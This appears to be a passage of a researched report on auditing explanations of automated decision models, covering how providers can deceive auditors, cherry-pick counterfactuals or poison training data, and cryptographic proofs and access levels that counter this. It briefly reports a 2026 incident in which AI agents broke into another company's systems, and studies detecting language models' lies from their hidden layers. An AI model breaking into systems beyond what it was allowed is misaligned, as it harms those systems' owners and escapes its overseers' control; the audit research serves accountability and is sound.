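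Explanations that save an auditor time can also help a competitor copy the model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes how to build exact working copies of decision trees and tree ensembles from optimal counterfactuals. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses the copying of ReLU neural networks and relates the error in the copy to the number of counterfactuals. A provider therefore has a commercial reason to limit how many exact counterfactuals it gives out, even if it has nothing to hide from an auditor.

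### When the provider may be lying

A provider under investigation could answer the auditor's queries with a different, fairer model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that if every decision and explanation comes from the substitute, the auditor cannot detect the switch from the answers. The auditor needs some real decisions from another source, such as letters that past applicants received, to check whether the model answering the queries gives those people the same decisions.

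Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested a subtler deception, in which the provider answers a query with the model's real output for another input. They took each false answer from the closest input for which the model made the opposite decision with similar confidence. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, then trained detectors to distinguish honest answers from swapped ones and tested the detectors on classifiers left out of that training.

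Detectors given only the decisions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It stayed at about 0.50 whether the training data included one query per classifier or 1,400, because a yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it. Detectors did better when also given the model's raw score, and better still with access to its internal states.

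The detectors judged one answer at a time, so the experiment does not show that an auditor with a collection of genuine decisions would fail. In the same study, queries were enough for a different task, estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. Accuracy on that task depended mainly on the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model, and access to internal states helped little.

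If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, the auditor can test the explanations against the decisions. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether a counterfactual is really the closest by testing random inputs that are no further from the original than the provider's counterfactual. Whenever one of these inputs gets a different decision from the original, it becomes the new candidate for the closest counterfactual, and the auditor searches within that shorter distance.

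This procedure can expose a false claim of minimality, but it works poorly when there are many features. Most of the space inside a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so nearly all random inputs are about as far away as the provider's counterfactual. With 20 features, the chance that a random input is less than half as far away is 1 in 1,048,576.

Checking an explanation can take more queries than testing the model without it. Anchors come with a stated accuracy, which is the share of inputs within the range that get the same decision. Verifying this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 queries, according to the bound that Yadav and colleagues use. Random testing needs only about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting a feature that affects 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects the provider of lying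 should ignore its anchors and test the model directly.

Developers can also build models that mislead audits that rely on explanations, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Pooling decisions and explanations

Applicants usually can't query the model, but they could pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many people would have to take part. In their framework, an auditor sees the data, decisions and explanations of n people drawn at random, and can't choose any inputs.

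A local explanation can be defined as a region R around the person's data and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f within R. Suppose the lender tells the declined applicant, "We decline people in income bands 1 and 2 with three years or less of clean credit." The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "decline". The loan model has one exception in this region. It approves members of the protected group in income band 2 with three years of clean credit, because they score 22.

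Three quantities describe a provider's explanations:

- The local loss of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree: L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]. If the approved applicants make up 2% of the region, the local loss is 2%.
- The explainability loss is the share of all people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses. With γ at 5%, the lender's explanation would be acceptable.
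- The locality, λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that the provider uses.

The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss. If nobody else in the pool falls within an applicant's region, the explanation will fit the evidence no matter how the model treats other people in that region. Small regions therefore make explanations harder to check.

The lower bound expresses this as a number of people. Let ε be the larger of two tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share, both less than 1/48. For any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be outside these tolerances at least a third of the time if

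n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. This holds for γ below 1/3 and nearly any realistic population, even if each explanation is just a range for every feature and a single decision.

The upper bound shows how many people are enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance for the estimated share. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size require about ten times as many people.

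The procedure behind the upper bound uses some people in the pool to test the explanations that the others received. Suppose the auditor sets γ at 10%, only needs to distinguish local losses of 9% from 11%, and wants to estimate the share of bad explanations to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The procedure then requires about 52,000 people in each region. Even if every region covered a tenth of the population, the pool would need more than half a million people.

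Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that covers a ball around it must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one-ninth with three features and about 1 in 1.16 billion with 20. With 20 features, on average at least 1.16 billion people would have to join the pool before one fell within the region.

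Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images have the same problem, though real data need not look like nested spheres. A map of the important pixels in one photograph is little use for understanding any other, so the region where it applies contains almost no other photographs. They expect anchors for small tables of data to be easier to check, because the method looks for large regions.

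They conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations of complex models with many features, and that an auditor needs more access. Even query access helps, because the auditor can create inputs inside a region instead of waiting for people who fall within it. However small the region is, about 740 inputs drawn at random from the people who could fall within it are enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor would still need to know what realistic inputs look like and where the region ends, which providers that report only a gradient do not normally disclose.

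Shapley methods fall outside the framework because their attributions don't specify a region or a rule for deciding the cases within it. The bounds therefore don't show how many people it would take to check a Shapley attribution. An applicant who is told "income: 9 points" can't tell which other decisions would contradict it.

### Detecting a cherry-picked counterfactual

A counterfactual can be valid and still be a misleading choice, because there are usually many valid ones to choose from. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by reference to the provider's explanation specification. Take every explanation that the specified models and methods could produce for an input x, and rank them by the specified measure of quality, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

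rankₓ(e) > 1

which means that another explanation should have come first. The provider's motive doesn't matter under this definition.

However, the auditor sees only the specification that the provider states, which may differ from the one it used. In the loan model, a lender would be cherry-picking if it had settled on raw distance, which favours the credit-record change, but reported the income change. It could hide this by telling the auditor that it divides each change by that feature's typical spread, which favours the income change. The auditor would then find that the explanation matched the stated specification. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

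They distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The stated models, methods, code, seeds and ranking rule | Explanations that the stated procedure would not have ranked first, but not alternatives that the provider tried and left out |
| Partial procedural access | Only some of these, such as code without seeds, or a model available only through queries | Some inconsistencies, but seldom whether an unusual result was due to selection or chance |
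| Explanation-only access | The explanations that people received | Almost nothing, unless the explanations contradict a known limit on the model |

To test full access, the researchers simulated an audit with the Adult dataset of census records. The provider used a random forest with a fixed seed and ran DiCE's random search with ten seeds, which gave ten candidate explanations for each person. It secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor received the code, the seeds and a false account of how the provider chose among the candidates.

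When the provider falsely claimed to have chosen the closest candidate, the auditor detected this within the first ten cases. Some of the reported explanations were further from the original than other candidates, and none was closer than the closest of those other candidates.

When the provider claimed to have chosen the candidate that changed the fewest features, the same ten cases showed no discrepancy. Candidates often tie on this measure, because the number of features changed is always a small whole number. The provider could usually find one that tied for the fewest changes without changing the sensitive features. After checking 100 cases, the auditor found eight in which another candidate changed fewer features than the reported one.

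If 8% of cases would reveal a discrepancy, ten cases chosen at random would show none 43% of the time. The auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A stated rule for breaking ties would make the test stricter, because the auditor could check for one particular explanation instead of accepting any that changed the same number of features.

An auditor can prove that an explanation is cherry-picked under the stated specification by finding one better candidate, but must compare it with every candidate to prove that it isn't. This was feasible with ten seeds per person, but if the provider may use any seed, another run could always produce a better explanation. Even checking all ten stated seeds would not show whether the provider had first tried a thousand others.

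Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor with partial access can't detect cherry-picking from the average quality of the explanations. On measures of distance and realism, the cherry-picked explanations fell well within the range that different seeds produced, often near the middle.

Applicants can sometimes show that a provider has misdescribed its model by using only the explanations they received. Suppose a bank says its model is linear. It tells one declined applicant that they would have been approved if they had earned more than €50,000, and tells another, of a different gender, that they would have been approved if they had earned less. In a linear model, a higher income either always helps or always hurts, so either the model is not linear or at least one explanation is false. A flexible model, such as a large neural network, could produce both explanations, so they would not contradict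 the bank if it had said it used one.

An auditor may be able to find discrimination without proving cherry-picking. In another of the paper's examples, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man, which an auditor with query access could discover by changing only the gender in her application. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with fewer changes. To show that it had broken this rule, the auditor would also need to know that the rule was in place before the lender chose the explanation.

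## Access and proofs that make an explanation verifiable

How much an auditor can check depends largely on what the provider is willing to do. The least demanding step is to give up the freedom to choose an explanation after seeing the alternatives. The provider can also use computing time to prove how it produced an explanation, or disclose some of what it keeps secret about the model.

### Fixing the specification in advance

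Because cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues prefer to remove the choices that allow it. They recommend that providers disclose every parameter setting, every relevant random seed and the computing budget for the search. Providers should state the budget as a number of model evaluations or iterations, because a time limit allows more searching on faster hardware.

If a method uses randomness, a policy should govern its random seeds. The policy could require the provider to declare a set of seeds beforehand or to combine the results from several. Hinns and colleagues also want sectors such as banking to agree on common distance measures, permitted changes, model types and search methods, which would give each lender fewer choices.

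The specification also needs a rule for ties. Suppose the lender counts only whole income bands and whole years, and divides each change by the typical spread, which is 1 band for income and 0.5 years for credit record. For the declined applicant, (2, 3, 0), one more income band has a size of 1 and one more year of credit record has a size of 2. A change in group membership counts as 1, so it ties with income for the smallest change. If the lender breaks ties by the order of the questions on its form, and income comes first, it can follow its specification and never tell this applicant about group membership. Hinns and colleagues treat frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule is too coarse. Here, the lender could fix the problem by reporting every tied explanation.

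The provider can show that it chose the specification in advance by filing a dated copy with a regulator before making any decisions. An auditor who later reruns the specification and gets the same explanation knows that the provider did not tailor it to that applicant. But the provider may have tried dozens of specifications on last year's applicants and filed the one whose explanations mentioned group membership least often. Mahale's filability criterion would make this harder, because it requires most defensible specifications to agree.

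### Proving the computation without revealing the model

Rerunning the specification requires the model, which the provider may want to keep secret. Two cryptographic tools can help.

The provider computes a string, called a commitment, from the model's parameters and a random number, and publishes it. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the provider can't feasibly find different parameters that match it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the committed model is true, such as "this model declines this application", and reveals nothing else about the model. If the statement is false, the provider has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes the check.

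*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that has passed an audit and whose customers want to know that it still uses the audited model. The insurer can publish a commitment to the model during the audit, then attach to each later decision a proof that the committed model produced it.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply the same tools to explanations. Their system covers one method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple linear model to the original model's decisions on inputs near the applicant's. LIME draws random inputs z₁ to zₙ around the applicant x and finds the coefficients w that minimise

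Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁, where πᵢ = exp(−‖x − zᵢ‖² / σ²)

The weights πᵢ make closer inputs count more, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term ‖w‖₁ penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes the less useful ones to zero. The features with the largest coefficients form the explanation.

ExpProof works as follows:

1. Before any applications arrive, the provider publishes the model's architecture and commits to its parameters and to a secret random number. It also publishes or commits to LIME's settings.
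2. The applicant submits an application along with another random number.
3. The provider adds the two numbers together and generates the nearby inputs from the sum. Neither side can steer the sample, so the provider can't try seeds until it gets a flattering explanation.
4. The provider runs the committed model on the application and the nearby inputs, and fits the linear model.
5. The provider sends the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the sampling, the model's outputs, the weights, the fit and the selection of the largest coefficients.
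6. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The provider supplies numbers that establish a lower bound on the formula's value, because repeating the whole fit inside the proof would be slow. If the reported coefficients bring the value within a small agreed margin of that bound, they must be close to the best possible.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 nearby inputs per explanation. The neural networks had fewer than 1,000 parameters, and the random forests had five or six trees. The table gives averages measured on a server with 64 processors, for a version of LIME that weights all nearby inputs equally. Another variant, BorderLIME, first searches outwards from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then fits the linear model around the nearest point where it changed.

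| Model and method | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

Across all the versions of standard LIME tested on neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was no larger than about 13 KB. An applicant could check such a proof on an ordinary computer. This would help people such as CK, who may otherwise have to leave the checking to an authority or court because of a trade secret.

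The computation needed to create the proof is a bigger obstacle, because the proof must cover the model's output for every nearby input, and each output takes more computation to prove in a larger model. *FairZK* (2025) reports creating a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, but that proof concerned the model's fairness, so it doesn't show that LIME explanations could be proved as quickly at that size.

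### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid ExpProof proof shows that the provider ran the stated method on the committed model, but not that the method describes the model's behaviour well.

Suppose the lender uses LIME to explain its decision on the applicant (2, 3, 0), treats group membership as an ordinary number, and samples inputs within 0.05 of the applicant on every feature. The highest score in that range is 2.05 × 3.05² + 4 × 0.05, or about 19.3. The model therefore declines every sampled input, and LIME gives all three features a coefficient of zero. The lender could attach a valid proof to this explanation, even though changing group membership to 1 would reverse the decision.

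BorderLIME is meant to avoid such empty explanations. Yadav and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from the proofs. They measured how often the linear model made the same decision as the original model on 1,000 inputs near the applicant. BorderLIME matched or beat standard LIME on this test, which did not cover more distant inputs.

The provider could also commit to a model it has trained to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof of training, which ExpProof does not include. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular program that builds models out of decision trees. With this proof, a provider can show that it trained the model correctly on a committed dataset without revealing the model or the dataset.

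Even a correctly trained model can mislead an auditor if the provider has tampered with the training data. Luck and colleagues describe an attack by an insurer that knows which cases an auditor will use. The insurer puts those cases in its training data with the right answers, then surrounds each one with near-copies labelled "deny". A decision tree trained honestly on this data gets the audit cases right and denies almost everyone else. In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. In a version aimed at fairness audits, the model makes random decisions on the audit cases, so that the groups look equal, and bases all other decisions on the sensitive feature.

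Luck and colleagues judged six of nine recent certification schemes to be at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography was sound, but it certified the model's behaviour only on a fixed set of cases. They propose testing the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. For an audit of explanations, the provider should therefore commit to the model and the explanation specification before the auditor selects any applications.

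### How much access an auditor needs

Investigators can be allowed into a company's offices and still lack useful access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

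Query access is also worth less if the provider knows which queries belong to an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit that compares the approval rates of two groups. If the true gap is d, the largest permitted gap is ε and the smaller group has n people in the audit, a provider that wants to pass must falsify at least

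(d − ε) × n

answers. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, two false answers can hide an excess of one percentage point.

Godinot and colleagues' solution makes the provider answer a much larger set of queries. The auditor then retrieves only the answers it wants, using an encryption method that hides its choice from the provider. They prove that the provider must then falsify substantially more answers to hide the same gap. An auditor who already knows some of the true answers is therefore more likely to notice.

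In the study that found decisions alone useless for detecting swapped answers, Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together:

- access, from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- compute, meaning the size of the neural network that did the auditor's work

They trained this network from scratch for each combination of resources, with 64 runs per combination. The table shows the results for three tasks. The first is scored by the average error in an estimate, and the other two by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

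| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger auditing networks | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect an answer computed from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
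| Detect a language model's lies | 4 models with 24–72 billion parameters | First hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The gap between two groups is the difference between the model's average outputs for each, so an auditor who has enough outputs gains little from seeing the model's internals. In lie detection, more transcripts could partly replace access to internals. Auditing networks that saw no hidden layers reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while those that saw one hidden layer reached 0.92 with 100. Networks that had both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98.

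These figures may not carry over to real audits. The small classifiers used only five features, and the researchers could train their auditing networks on cases with known answers. The lie detectors mostly learned to recognise the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others, and more data sometimes made the drop larger. The study's charts also show whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test data, which inflates the results. However, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

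None of the study's three tasks was to check an explanation, but it still supports basing an auditor's access on the claim being checked, as Goyal and colleagues recommend.

### A worked audit of the loan model

Suppose the lender tells the declined applicant, (2, 3, 0), that group membership played no part in the decision. It offers as evidence Integrated Gradients attributions of 6 for income, 12 for credit record and 0 for group membership, with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline. The arithmetic is correct, but group membership is 0 for both the applicant and the baseline, so its attribution would be zero however the model used it. The auditor therefore has to test the claim directly.

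The auditor should request:

- the stored application, the decision and its date
- the version of the model that made the decision, and any commitment to it that the lender published beforehand
- the full explanation specification, with evidence of when the lender fixed it
- a description of any step outside the model in which staff or other software could have used group membership

The auditor should also collect decision letters directly from past applicants, in case the lender answers queries with a different model from the one it uses on applicants. The auditor can then send only a few queries.

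| Input | Result | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | 18, declined | The model gives the recorded decision |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, declined | The attributions add up to the right total |
| (2, 3, 1) | 22, approved | Group membership changes the decision |

The results for (2, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1) refute the lender's claim, even if the auditor sees only the decisions. Two letters could also refute it without any queries, if the same version of the model declined one person with (2, 3, 0) and approved another with (2, 3, 1).

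The outcome would be less clear if the lender's model gave the extra 4 points only to applicants in income band 3 or above. Both (2, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1) would then score 18, and the lender would be right that group membership did not affect this decision, though it might still affect someone else's. With income bands from 1 to 10 and credit records from 0 to 10 whole years, the auditor can use 220 queries to test all 110 pairs of applicants who differ only in group membership. Only one pair would get different decisions: (4, 2, 0) scores 16 and fails, while (4, 2, 1) scores 20 and passes.

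Seeing the scores as well as the decisions would make the search much easier, because 88 of the 110 pairs would have different scores. A difference in score shows that the model uses group membership, but not that group membership has ever changed a decision.

If the decision is the same within each of the 110 pairs, the auditor has shown that group membership changes no decision within that range of whole values, for the model that answered the queries. The lender might also be able to prove this without granting query access. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify a neural network's fairness while keeping the network confidential.

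The queries would not prove that the same model made the applicant's decision unless the lender had committed to the model beforehand and could prove that the committed model produced that decision. Matching past letters would be weaker evidence, since a substitute model could agree with the original on those cases and differ on others. The queries also would not show whether a staff member had considered group membership when entering the data or reviewing the result.

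The lender could also remove group membership from the model and add a feature that closely correlates with it, such as the applicant's postcode. Every pair of applicants who differed only in group membership would then get the same decision, however much the use of postcodes disadvantaged one group. The auditor would need to compare decisions across real applicants from both groups and test the effect of changing the postcode to detect this disadvantage.
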